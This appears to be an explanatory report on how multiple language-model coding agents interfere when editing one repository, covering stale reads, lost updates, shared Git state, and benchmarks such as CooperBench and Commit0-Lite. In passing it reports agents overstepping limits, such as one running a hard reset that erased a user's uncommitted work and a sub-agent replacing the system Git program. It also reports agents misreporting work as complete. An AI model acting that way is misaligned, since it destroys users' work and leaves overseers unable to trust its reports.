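# Coordination failures when several language-model agents edit one shared artifact

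## Agents, shared artifacts and version control

Coordination failures happen when several language-model agents edit a shared artifact at the same time and damage each other's work, even though each acts sensibly on the information it has. The artifact is usually a code repository, the folder of files that makes up a piece of software, but it could equally be a document. Human programmers have had the same problem for decades, and most of the remedies researchers now try on agents come from the tools those programmers built.

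### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads the task and the record of everything so far, reasons about what to do next, and requests an action through a tool such as a file editor or a command line. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes an agent that works on research papers. It has a command shell, a tool for running Python code, a web browser and a reader that opens long documents a page at a time. Its loop continues until the model ends the run or time runs out. Each pass through the loop is called an iteration, and the full sequence of an agent's steps on a task is called its trajectory.

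An agent sees the artifact only through its context, the text the model reads at each turn. If it opens a file at iteration 10 and someone else rewrites that file at iteration 30, the old version is still in the agent's context at iteration 40, and nothing in the basic loop signals that it is out of date. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states formally that what an agent writes depends only on its "read snapshot", not on the true state of the repository. The snapshot lists the files the agent has read and the version of each at the time of reading.

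Long trajectories further degrade an agent's view of the shared artifact because its context fills up. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) describe a team in which a summarizer periodically compresses the managing agent's history, keeping a few items such as the list of finished tasks and the unresolved errors. An agent may therefore be working from a summary of information that was already old.

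### Why anyone uses a team

Some tasks are too big for one agent to finish within the iteration limit researchers set. Geng and Neubig gave a single agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, up to 100 iterations to rebuild each of 16 software libraries. It finished the small library cachetools in 44 iterations, with every test passing. It used all 100 on eight others, including the largest, babel, on which it made almost no progress.

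Geng and Neubig doubled the single agent's iteration cap to 200 and gained very little. In some cases, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the task of reimplementing research papers, the score fell. One reason is that the single agent stopped after 67 iterations on average on the paper task, so the cap rarely limited it. Starace and colleagues had earlier found that the score of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, mostly went flat after the first hour of a 36-hour run. For the models in these experiments, giving one agent more steps was a weak substitute for using more agents, though newer models may well make better use of a long budget.

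A team lets each agent read and work on only part of the artifact. Usually one agent, the manager, divides and assigns the work, and the others, the engineers, carry it out. The team also gets more iterations in total. Geng and Neubig allowed the manager 50 iterations and each engineer 80. On the libraries, their team of four engineers used an average of 313 iterations, compared with 85 for the single agent. The extra iterations may explain some of the team's advantage on the libraries, since even the single agent's doubled cap of 200 is well below 313. That explanation is weaker for the papers, where the team used only 168.

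The other attraction of a team is speed, but the team was slower than the single agent on both libraries and papers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it took 1,583 seconds per library against 693 for the single agent, at about four times the cost. On the papers it took 2,080 seconds against 1,804. The engineers worked in parallel, but their results went into the main copy one at a time, each waiting on tests, and these waits cancelled out the time saved.

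### A toy repository

A small made-up program for a shop is enough to explain the rest of the vocabulary. It has three files of code and some tests:

```
prices.py     parse_price("3.50") returns 350, a number of cents
              format_price(350) returns "3.50"
cart.py       uses parse_price
              total(items) adds up a list of prices, in cents
invoice.py    uses total and format_price
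              render(items) writes the customer's bill
tests/        checks for each of the functions above
```

`cart.py` depends on `prices.py` because it imports a function from that file, and `invoice.py` depends on both. `cart.py` relies on the interface of `parse_price` (its name, what it takes in and what it returns), not on the code inside it. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one function on a known input and checks the result, for example that `total(["3.50", "1.25"])` equals 475.

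Suppose someone then decides that prices should be in dollars and changes `parse_price` to return 3.5. The new function is reasonable, but `total` now gives 4.75 and its test fails, although nobody has edited `cart.py`. Most of the hard cases are larger versions of this problem.

Programmers keep such a project under version control, nearly always with a program called Git. A commit is a snapshot of the whole project, stored in a permanent history. Git's glossary defines a branch as "a line of development", meaning a series of commits that can grow without affecting any other series. Merging a branch brings its contents into another branch. Git finds what has changed on each branch since they split and applies both sets of changes together.

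Git can usually merge branches without help. If one branch changes `parse_price` and another changes `format_price` much further down the same file, Git combines the changes. If both branches change the line in `total` that does the adding, one to subtract a discount and the other to add tax, Git can't merge them automatically, and the result is a merge conflict. Magit is a popular Git interface, and its *Resolving Conflicts* explains that Git then puts both versions into the file between special markers, and someone has to decide how to join them. Git's *Advanced Merging* recommends merging a long-lived branch repeatedly as work proceeds, so that conflicts are small and frequent instead of all arriving at the end.

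A Git working tree, the ordinary folder of project files, shows one branch at a time. Two agents working in that folder edit the same files on disk, so one agent's unfinished edits immediately appear in the files the other is using. The command `git worktree` can attach additional working trees to the same repository, each in its own folder and normally on its own branch, with a shared stored history. Typing `git worktree add ../agent-a` in the toy repository creates a branch called `agent-a` and a folder with a separate copy of the shop's files. By default, Git's manual page explains, the command refuses to open a branch that another worktree already has open. The manual gives the example of a programmer who has to make an urgent fix in the middle of other work. The same approach extends naturally to agents, with each using its own worktree and the branches merged afterwards.

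The rest of this report uses three terms for coordination failures. Interference occurs when one agent's change destroys another's work or invalidates something that work relied on. For example, one agent might switch `parse_price` to dollars while another is writing `total` in cents. Miscoordination occurs when agents divide, order or combine their work wrongly, even if their edits don't collide. For example, both agents might write a `format_price`, or neither might. Execution instability is large variation in a team's results caused by which agent got which task, when it got it, and the order in which the changes landed.

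### The two benchmarks

Most of the measurements come from two sets of tasks. In Commit0-Lite, an agent or a team receives a real Python library with the working code removed. The function names and the original test suite remain, and the job is to write the missing code until the tests pass. Some of the 16 libraries, such as cachetools, are small. Others, such as babel, which formats dates and numbers for different languages, and jinja, which fills in templates for web pages, have thousands of tests, and their files depend heavily on one another. In June 2026, Commit0 was still the test for building software from scratch on the leaderboard of OpenHands (2026), an open-source agent toolkit. Geng and Neubig ran their experiments on OpenHands, as did Liu and colleagues.

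Commit0-Lite is well suited to studying teams because import statements show which file depends on which, and anyone can run the tests during the work and get a concrete error back. However, part of it is now too easy. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Liu and colleagues' single agent passed every test in six of the 16 libraries and more than 99% in another two, so a team could show a real improvement on only the other eight.

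PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce a machine-learning paper's results by writing code from scratch, without looking at the original code. Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers from a 2024 conference and wrote a rubric for each with one of its authors. Each rubric is a tree of requirements that branches down to single points a judge can pass or fail, and the 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these points in total. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the score at the root is the final result. The judge is a language model, o3-mini, which reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human graders, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

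Running all this is expensive, so both team studies used a cut-down version, PaperBench Code-Dev. It drops the requirements about running experiments and matching results, and the judge only reads the code to check whether each required piece appears present and correct. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that this is a noisy substitute, with a correlation of 0.48 between the two versions for o1.

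The noise in the grading probably makes Code-Dev understate the damage from parts that don't fit together. The original judge grades each requirement separately, with at most the ten most relevant files in view, and in Code-Dev nobody runs the program. If one engineer writes a module that returns cents and another writes a module that expects dollars, each may look correct and earn its points, but a test suite that ran the two together would fail. A high Code-Dev score is therefore better evidence that a team covered the work than that the pieces fit.

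Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Geng and Neubig used GPT-5-mini as judge. Liu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the model for some of the agents it graded. Starace and colleagues hide the rubric from the agent, but the manager's instructions in Geng and Neubig's experiment mention that a rubric file may be available. Comparisons within one study are more reliable.

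### Macro and weighted pass rates

On Commit0-Lite there are two ways to turn 16 libraries into one number, and they can disagree about who won. The macro pass rate takes the share of tests passed in each library and averages those shares, so every library counts the same. The weighted pass rate divides all tests passed by all tests there are, so a library with thousands of tests counts for far more than one with a few dozen. Take two invented repositories, one with 10 tests and one with 990:

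| | Small repository (10 tests) | Large repository (990 tests) | Macro pass rate | Weighted pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 10 passed | 99 passed | 55% | 10.9% |
| Team B | 3 passed | 594 passed | 45% | 59.7% |

Team A wins by ten points on the macro rate and loses by almost fifty on the weighted one.

Macro and weighted pass rates also rank systems differently in real data. Liu and colleagues used the model Qwen 3.6 Plus to compare a single agent with STORM, their system for teams in a shared workspace. The single agent had the higher macro rate (75.3% against 70.5%), but STORM had a much higher weighted rate (61.4% against 34.0%). The reversal is largely due to babel, a big library where the pass rate was 3.6% for the single agent and 74.2% for STORM. On jinja, another big library, the single agent's pass rate was 98.8% and STORM's was zero.

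Geng and Neubig's main scores on Commit0-Lite are macro rates, which average across libraries, while Liu and colleagues report both macro and micro rates. The macro rate has its own weakness because the benchmark has so few libraries. If one library goes from complete failure to complete success, the average rises by more than six points, about as much as the whole gain Geng and Neubig measured for their team of agents with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

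## How concurrent edits interfere

When two agents work on one repository, each alternates between reading and writing files, and the damage depends on the order of those reads and writes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that many failures people blame on poor coordination are really of this kind. Database researchers have studied such failures since the 1970s under the name concurrency control, the rules that stop simultaneous reads and writes from corrupting shared data.

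### Stale reads

The paper's main example is a rename. Agent A is writing `main.py`, which will call the function `f_A` from `utils.py`. Agent B is tidying `utils.py` and renames `f_A` to `func_A`. The minutes in this timeline and the next two are invented.

| Minute | Agent A | Agent B | `utils.py` on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reads `utils.py` and finds `f_A` | | defines `f_A` |
| 1 | reasons about `main.py` | reads `utils.py` | defines `f_A` |
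| 2 | still reasoning | writes `utils.py` with the new name | defines `func_A` |
| 3 | writes `main.py`, which imports `f_A` | | defines `func_A` |

The next time anyone runs `main.py`, it fails with `ImportError: cannot import name 'f_A' from 'utils'`, an error shown in the slides for *Position*. This is a stale read, because A acted on content that B had changed since A read it.

It's hard to blame either agent, since B could have searched the whole repository for uses of `f_A` before renaming it and found none, because A hadn't yet written the call. Taking turns in either order would have worked, because either B would have found A's call in `main.py` and updated it, or A would have read the new name before writing the call. Database researchers use this as a test of correctness. They call a concurrent run serializable if its result matches one that the participants could have produced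 by working one after another. This run fails the test because neither order produces the broken import.

A and B also never wrote to the same file, so a check for files edited by both agents would miss the conflict. A rename is a mild case because the program crashes and the error message includes the missing function's name. If B had switched the toy shop's `parse_price` from cents to dollars, every import would still work, but the totals would be wrong.

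### Lost updates

A lost update requires both agents to write the same file. For example, A might make `parse_price` faster while B fixes a bug in `format_price`, which is in the same file, `prices.py`.

| Minute | Agent A | Agent B | `prices.py` on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reads version 1 | reads version 1 | version 1 |
| 3 | writes the file with a faster `parse_price` | still reasoning | has A's change |
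| 5 | has moved on | writes the file with a fixed `format_price` | has only B's change |

B started from version 1, so its write restores the old `parse_price`. There is no error message, and A has already reported its task as finished. The tests may well pass too, since the old function worked. A's function is erased if B's editing tool writes out the whole file, but would survive if the tool replaced only one matching passage in the file on disk.

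Lost updates occur in deployed software as well as in constructed examples. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own regression test.

### Stale corrections

Agents can also act on an outdated message. Suppose A sends out a plan with a mistake in it and B notices.

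| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A sends B and C a plan in which all prices are in cents |
| 1 | C reads the plan and starts writing `total` |
| 2 | B sends a correction: prices must be in dollars |
| 4 | C writes `total` in cents |
| 5 | C reads the correction |

An agent usually receives new messages between iterations, so a correction sent during a long stretch of reasoning has to wait. Yang and colleagues treat an agent's mailbox as shared state because other agents can write to it. On that view, a stale correction has the same structure as a stale file read.

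A related hazard has been described in game worlds such as Minecraft, where an agent acts on a message about a situation that another agent has since changed. In a code repository, an agent might rely on a message that all tests pass on the main branch, when another agent's edit has broken some of them since the message was sent.

### The time between reading and writing

Yang and colleagues' central point is a "temporal asymmetry" in which a model reasons for seconds or minutes while a simple tool call takes milliseconds. An agent therefore spends most of the time between its read and its write reasoning, and other agents can change the artifact several times before it writes. Database transactions also have a gap between reading and writing, but it usually lasts milliseconds or less.

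Measurements of real agents broadly support this. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), model inference took 71–98% of running time across all the benchmarks and models. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), it took only 40–45% of task completion time, but starting the container and the agent took another 31–48%. Excluding that startup time, tools took about 20% of the time with a Claude Haiku model and 35% with a GLM model, so most of the working time went to reasoning.

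Some tool calls take much longer than milliseconds. *TraceLab* (2026) reports that coding agents' tool calls took 16.8 seconds on average. File reads and edits mostly took milliseconds to seconds, but for Claude, the 4.9% of calls that lasted over a minute accounted for 92% of all tool time. Slow tools make interference more likely because they give other agents more time to change a file between one agent's read and its edit. Waiting three minutes for a test suite leaves as much time for such changes as thinking for three minutes.

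### How the risk grows over a long trajectory

A simple model shows why long trajectories make this worse. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers are invented. An agent's read set is the collection of files its work depends on. Suppose other agents change files in A's read set at an average rate of λ per minute, with the changes arriving at random and independently of one another. If A takes T minutes from reading to writing, the chance that no change arrives in that time is e^(−λT). The chance of a stale write is therefore:

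P(stale write) = 1 − e^(−λT)

If λ = 0.03 per minute, or about one change every 33 minutes, and T = 2 minutes, the chance of a stale write is 1 − e^(−0.06), or about 6%. If A makes 50 such writes, re-reading its files before each one, and each write's chance of being stale is independent of the others, the chance that none is stale is e^(−3), or about 5%. The chance of at least one stale write is therefore about 95%.

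In practice, agents don't re-read everything before every write. If A reads its files once at the start and then writes every two minutes, the chance that at least one of 50 writes is stale is still 95%. But a single change now makes every later write stale until A reads again, so the expected number of stale writes rises from about 3 to about 35.

The rate λ rises with the number of other agents and with the size of the read set, which tends to be large. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that agents search entire repositories and pull in a lot of surrounding context.

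The model's least realistic assumption is that changes occur independently. Real changes come in bursts, as when an agent refactors five files within a minute. At the same average rate, bursts affect fewer writes but bring several changes at once to those they affect.

The formula also counts harmless stale writes. Lyu and colleagues argue that most changes to what an agent has read don't affect its plan, such as when another agent adds a line to a log. If only one change in ten matters, the chance of at least one harmful stale write in 50 falls from 95% to 26%.

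No single value of λT would suit every kind of work. Khan ran 300 sessions with GPT-4o on three kinds of task and found stale writes in 1%, 35% and 100% of cases. Khan designed the tasks at both extremes to give extreme results, so these figures show how much the rate depends on the work, not how common stale writes are.

Faster inference reduces conflicts if only one agent speeds up, but not if the whole team speeds up equally. Yang and colleagues suggest that it would help by shortening T, the time between read and write. But if the whole team doubles its speed, T halves and λ doubles, because the other agents make changes twice as often. The product λT stays the same, and so does the risk per write.

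### The Git index and other shared state

It is easy to forget that agents in the same folder share a Git index as well as source files. Each working tree has one index, a staging area that holds changes for the next commit. `git add` puts a change into the index, and a plain `git commit` records everything in it, whoever put it there. If agent A stages a file, agent B stages another and A then commits, A's commit includes B's file.

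The blog post *i told a sub agent to check before committing* (2026) describes one case. Its author had just warned a sub-agent that others might be using the same repository. Minutes later, the author added two files and committed without checking. The commit also included 32 deletions that two other agents had staged as part of unfinished work.

Mikhalev (2026), in *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, measured this interference with two scripts that repeatedly created a file, staged it and committed it in one shared folder. When the scripts committed immediately after staging, 19 of 382 commits contained the other script's file. When they waited 200 milliseconds between staging and committing, all 333 commits did. In a longer run without the pause, 4 of 2,000 files were never committed. When each script had its own worktree, and so its own index, neither problem occurred.

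Mikhalev used scripts, so the test shows how Git behaves but is weak evidence of how often agents run into the problem. But an agent that stages and commits in separate iterations will usually spend more than 200 milliseconds reasoning between the two. An agent that puts both commands on one line is closer to the case without a pause, where about 5% of commits went wrong.

Git locks the index while a command changes it. According to a guide by Augment Code, a company that makes coding agents, if two agents run Git commands in the same folder at once, the second gets an error about a file called `index.lock`. But the lock lasts for only one command, so a second agent can still stage a file between the first agent's `git add` and `git commit`.

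Separate worktrees solve the index problem but leave the agents on the same machine. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) lists ports, databases and external services among the things they still share. Popular AI (2026), in *Why AI coding agents still overwrite each other's work*, adds credentials and most of Git's refs, the names that point to commits. A worktree also doesn't stop an agent from working outside its folder. Popular AI cites a single report of this, from March 2026, in which a Claude Code user said an agent had run `git reset --hard origin/main` in the main checkout and erased about two days of uncommitted work.

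A shared test database can mislead an agent about its own code. If one agent's tests empty the shop's orders table while another's are counting the rows, the second agent gets a failure even though its code is correct, and it may then change the code unnecessarily. Similarly, unless a shared build cache, which keeps compiled results for reuse, tracks exactly which source produced each result, an agent may end up testing something another agent compiled. Simultaneous test runs can also slow all the agents down. Augment Code reports that the company Block built a queue so that its agents would take turns running resource-intensive commands.

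Agents can also interfere with each other by changing temporary files or system programs. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two sub-agents in Claude Code that both kept test data at `/tmp/t1`. When one replaced the data, the other unknowingly continued with the wrong files. In another case, a sub-agent replaced the system's Git program, so later commands in that run used the modified version.

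Lyu and colleagues measured a stale read on a running Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs packaged programs. Several services had a bad image (the wrong packaged version of their program). Agent A had to find and repair those services, while Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of the service `geo` that would later receive a little live traffic.

A first listed the services and found three to repair. B read `geo`'s image at 4.5 seconds and created the canary from it at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds, A repaired the three services it had found, which included `geo` but not the canary. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have had the good image. A and B changed separate things, so telling them not to touch each other's services would not have helped.

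### How often agents interfere

The best measurements of how often this happens come from Li and colleagues, who examined 1,062 coding runs in which a main agent could create sub-agents. The runs used three products, each with its own maker's model: Codex (GPT-5.4), Kimi Code (Kimi K3) and Claude Code (Claude Opus 5). Annotators read each full trajectory and found 804 coordination failures in 650 of the runs. A third of the failures, 267, involved shared state or merging. Of these, 213 were concurrent writes and 54 were contamination of a shared environment, such as the `/tmp/t1` case. The most common kind of concurrent write was overwriting a deliverable, which happened 120 times.

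Teams sometimes succeeded despite these instances. In one Codex run, the main agent wrote and built a file called `test5.rs`, and a sub-agent then replaced it with a differently organised version. The main agent noticed, reconciled the two and passed the official test, so the overwrite only caused extra work. However, the count may miss some interference. None of the 28 failure patterns specifically covers stale reads, which are harder to spot than overwritten files because the annotator has to work out what each agent had seen and when.

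Yang and colleagues support their case with weaker numbers. They cite MAST, a catalogue of agent-team failures by Cemri and colleagues (2025), in which 36.9% of failures come under "inter-agent misalignment", and they give stale reads and inconsistent state as the root cause. Khan regards concurrency failures as largely absent from the same catalogue, because the benchmarks behind such catalogues rarely make agents compete for shared state. The "misalignment" category is too broad to show which reading is right.

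The one-third figure from Li and colleagues is more direct evidence, but it supports a more modest claim. Shared state was the largest category of failure, but two-thirds of the failures had other causes, such as badly divided work or sub-agents that ran out of time.

### Are better models, database methods or matching copies enough?

Yang and colleagues argue that even better models will need special machinery to resolve conflicts, because a conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. They add that negotiating in natural language uses inference compute, that nobody can inspect or debug coordination that exists only in a model's weights, and that the data to train robust awareness of concurrency doesn't exist.

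The point about growing numbers is right about conflicts, because nothing in 1 − e^(−λT) directly measures how capable an agent is. But conflicts don't always cause damage. A better agent might re-read a file just before editing it, which would make T very short, or run the program afterwards and repair the broken import. The point about training data looks weak, because developers could produce the data by running agents together, and the paper itself recommends training models on examples of conflicts.

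Lyu and colleagues go further and write of the canary case that "No stronger model would act differently". That seems too strong, because A's final check listed the new canary and A decided it was outside the task. A more careful agent might have looked at the canary's image.

Even a better model can't react to a change that never reaches its context. Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent, a system that notifies an agent when something it has read changes and lets the agent decide whether its plan needs repair. Even DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model, misjudged the relevance of a notification in only 5 of 100 trials. This suggests that current models can often repair a conflict once they know about it, and that the surrounding software should detect it. Newer models alone haven't eliminated the problem. Concurrent writes made up 62.9% of the failure instances that Li and colleagues found for Codex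 with GPT-5.4.

Yang and colleagues argue that two existing database methods, locking and optimistic concurrency control, do not transfer directly to agents, which are slow, expensive and unpredictable. Others think such methods are enough. Locking lets an agent claim a file and keep others out until it has finished. Optimistic concurrency control lets every agent proceed, then rejects a write if what it relied on has changed. Yang and colleagues say that a lock can block the rest of the team for minutes while its holder thinks, and that a rejected write can waste minutes of paid reasoning. They discuss these trade-offs only qualitatively.

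Lyu and colleagues tested locking and optimistic control on ten pairs of tasks chosen to conflict. Without either method, the agents reached a correct result in only 13% of trials. Both methods made the results far more reliable but lost nearly all the speed gained by working in parallel. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast as doing the tasks one after another. Agents tended to read widely at the start, and then each needed to change something the other had locked for reading, which caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Optimistic control was 0.93 times as fast as doing the tasks one after another and used 1.83 times as many tokens. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast and used 1.15 times as many tokens.

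That is close to a worst case, since every pair of tasks was sure to conflict. Khan found less overhead with an optimistic method, about 8% more tokens on one workload. Locking used up to 1.6 times the tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. STORM, the shared-workspace system of Liu and colleagues, also adapts optimistic control. So the reply is convincing for textbook methods under heavy contention. Where conflicts are rarer, a fairly ordinary database technique may use few enough extra tokens to be practical.

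Copies of an artifact can be identical and still be wrong. CRDTs, data structures whose copies always reach the same state after exchanging edits, guarantee that the copies will match. Yang and colleagues reply to the view that this is enough by distinguishing agreement between copies from correctness, and the rename shows that they are right. Once all the edits have spread, every copy has `func_A` in `utils.py` and an import of `f_A` in `main.py`, so the program is broken in all of them. This is the strongest of the three replies because it doesn't depend on how fast or capable the models are. Matching copies are enough when edits are independent, as when two agents add separate entries to a list of release notes, but most code depends on other code.

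## Why agents that can talk to each other still miscoordinate

Agents can avoid some interference by telling each other what they are doing. If agent A had announced that `main.py` would call `f_A`, agent B could have left the name alone. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested how well this works by giving pairs of agents two related features to add to the same program and a way to message each other. The agents sent many messages, but the pairs did much worse than a single agent that wrote both features.

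### How CooperBench works

The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. Each task has a starting version of a library and two features to add to it. The features are small, with an average of 52 changed lines in one or two files. Eight of the authors created the features, tests and reference solutions. For each starting version, they also wrote a single solution that includes every feature and passes every test, which shows that the features can coexist. But they chose features that touch the same code, and in 77.3% of tasks the two reference solutions conflict.

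Each agent sees only its own feature. It works in its own container, an isolated environment with a separate copy of the code, and can take up to 100 actions. The agents can't see each other's files, so they can communicate only through plain-language messages. A message appears in the partner's prompt at the partner's next step.

When both agents have finished, the evaluation software merges their changes and runs both features' tests on the result. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. If an ordinary Git merge doesn't produce a passing result, the software tries a union merge, which keeps both sides' lines wherever they conflict. If that fails too, a small language model trained on merge conflicts tries to clean up what is left. In the baseline, one agent adds both features to one copy of the code, so no merge is needed.

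### Two changes to one function

One failed pair worked on Jinja, the template library that also appears in Commit0-Lite. Jinja's `groupby` filter collects items into groups, for example users by city. Agent 1 had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, which decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. It was supposed to be off by default, to match Jinja's existing sort filter. Agent 2 had to add `reverse`, which lists the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the same function signature, which should end up like this (simplified):

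```
def sync_do_groupby(environment, value, attribute,
                    default=None,
                    case_sensitive=False,   # Agent 1's feature
                    reverse=False):         # Agent 2's feature
```

The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about where to edit. Agent 1 claimed lines 1161–1230 and told Agent 2 to put `reverse` straight after `case_sensitive`. Agent 2 replied that it would wait for Agent 1 to finish, although it could not see the finished code. Agent 2 then put both options in its own patch to avoid a merge conflict and reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default, a mistake neither agent noticed.

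Khatua and colleagues describe this as good spatial coordination (who edits which lines) and poor semantic coordination (what the code should do). They argue that one message containing the exact text `case_sensitive: bool = False` would have prevented the failure. They write that both agents added both options, but the patch they show from Agent 1 has only one. They also quote Agent 2's message about the wrong default but don't show its code. Still, the agents clearly never agreed on the default.

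The two agents discussed little but line numbers, probably in part because of their prompt. It told them to prevent merge conflicts, specify exact line ranges and divide files into non-overlapping sections. It didn't tell them to agree on names, defaults or return values. Khatua and colleagues report that rewriting the prompt helped only marginally, but the rewrites they describe dealt mainly with merge conflicts and status updates.

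### One agent does better than two

All five models did worse in pairs:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

The paper's summary figures don't exactly match its data. Khatua and colleagues give 25% as the success rate for pairs of GPT-5 or Claude agents, slightly below the actual rates. They put the drop in success from pairing at 30% in the abstract, around 50% for the leading models in the introduction, and 41% in an appendix that adjusts for difficulty. Across all five models, single agents succeeded about 1,040 times and pairs about 560 times, a drop of 46%, so the 30% figure is too low as an average.

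In a small experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop is expected, because each extra agent adds another feature that has to pass. If features passed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, three agents would succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual rates were lower, so the extra agents probably also interfered with each other.

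### Fewer conflicts, same success

Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps, split fairly evenly between plans, questions and updates. Khatua and colleagues also ran the same tasks with messaging turned off. GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time either way, while Claude pairs succeeded 27.3% of the time without messages and 25.9% with them. Messaging clearly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but it made no statistically significant difference to any model's success rate.

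The forgiving merge procedure explains much of this. With an ordinary Git merge alone, messages raised GPT-5's success from 13.9% to 20.4% and Claude's from 12.3% to 16.7%, though MiniMax and Qwen3-Coder pairs did slightly worse with them. The union merge then removed the advantage, bringing GPT-5 to about 26.7% with or without messages. The agents had used their messages to avoid conflicts that a crude automatic merge could resolve anyway. Communication can therefore help some models when changes go through a plain Git merge and nobody resolves the conflicts.

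Many messages were also of little use. A model that screened the conversations found repeated information in up to 37% of them, depending on which model the agents used. Unanswered questions and vague replies affected up to 21%.

### Expectation, commitment and communication

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and gave each a main cause. They attributed 42% to expectation, 32% to commitment and 26% to communication. With only 50 runs, even the order is uncertain, and the true share for expectation could plausibly be from 29% to 56%.

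In an expectation failure, one agent explains what it is doing and the other carries on as if that work didn't exist. For example, two agents working on the Outlines library both had to edit `prompts.py`. One said its new function would call `get_global_filters()`, which its partner was writing. The partner said exactly where it would insert the code for the filters. Each had the information it needed, but the merge still failed because the first agent made its edits without allowing for the partner's code.

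Sometimes an agent acknowledges a warning and then ignores it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that their changes would conflict if both added the `guid` type, a pattern for recognising identifiers. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including `guid`. The merged program kept the partner's version, which lacked the curly braces the pattern needed, and the tests failed.

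A commitment failure occurs when an agent doesn't do what it promised. In one case, an agent promised to add a bypass check at lines 100–104 that would run first in `get()`. It later reported the work complete, but the merged code had no such check. Its partner had relied on the promise and couldn't see the agent's branch to verify it.

Communication failures are the simplest of the three. In one run, an agent faced with a conflict asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer. Both agents kept working from assumptions that might not have matched.

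Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that training contributes to expectation failures, because developers train models to distrust claims they can't check, and an agent in a separate workspace has to rely on such claims. They didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that the agents had no way to check these claims. A human programmer who couldn't open a colleague's branch would make some of the same mistakes.

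GPT-5 also labeled the visible symptoms in all the failed runs, and human experts agreed with its labels in 48 of 50 cases. The most common symptoms were overlapping work (33.2%) and incompatible designs (29.7%). Broken commitments made up only 3.7% of the symptoms, although commitment accounted for 32% of the causes. A broken commitment can show up as another symptom, such as a claim nobody can verify, but so large a gap suggests that the causes depend heavily on interpretation, so the symptom percentages are more reliable.

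MAST, the 2025 catalogue by Cemri and colleagues, was a precursor to this work. Khatua and colleagues labeled symptoms with a similar procedure but studied only agents writing code in separate workspaces.

Successful pairs tended to make specific agreements, but such agreements were rare. In one pair, an agent offered its partner two complete ways to divide the work, each stating who would add which class and who would handle the exports, and the partner chose the first. Others agreed on exact line ranges, which Khatua and colleagues say makes conflict impossible. That is true only of textual conflicts, since the `groupby` pair had also divided up the lines and still miscoordinated.

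### Duplicated work before a pull request

Overlapping work can begin before anyone writes code, when two agents choose the same task. The overlap often leaves no trace in the project's history, because an agent that finds its task already done may never open a pull request, which is how programmers usually submit a finished change for review before merging. In the toy shop, two agents might both write `format_price`, and reviewers would see only the version that arrived first.

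Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, measured this kind of duplication with a coordination tool called grite, which Sarkar built. The tool stores a shared log of tasks inside Git. It also offers locks on tasks, which expire after a set time unless the holder renews them. With 32 simulated agents choosing from a common pool of tasks, the results were:

| | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Distinct tasks finished per round |
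|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 2.33 |
| Locks only | 64% | 3.84 |
| Locks and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 8.00 |

Locks alone helped only a little because they only stop two agents from doing a task at the same time. Once the first agent releases its lock, another can take the task and do it again. The agents need information about which tasks are finished as well as which are in progress.

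These agents were simple programs with fixed rules, and their tasks contained no code. The zero in the last row was almost guaranteed because Sarkar programmed the agents to skip any task the record listed as finished. Language-model agents might ignore the record, or write nearly the same function under two different task names. The experiment is good evidence for why locks aren't enough, but it can't show how much work real teams duplicate. Sarkar also suggests that hidden duplication and conflict may help explain why projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, but leaves testing this to future work.

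### Are the tasks simply too hard?

Task difficulty alone can't explain the poor results of pairs in CooperBench, because the single agent had to write the same two features and pass the same tests. However, the single agent could run the two features together as it worked, while each agent in a pair saw only half of the final program until the evaluation. The gap in results therefore reflects the pairs' inability to test the combined program, as well as any lack of skill at working together.

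In a later version of the paper, presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues looked at pairs of features that the agents could each solve alone. Even the best models failed on about half of these pairs. This is strong evidence against the objection, although some of the failures may be due to chance, since an agent that solves a feature once may fail on the next attempt. If each agent could repeat its success 80% of the time, both would do so in only 64% of runs, even with perfect coordination.

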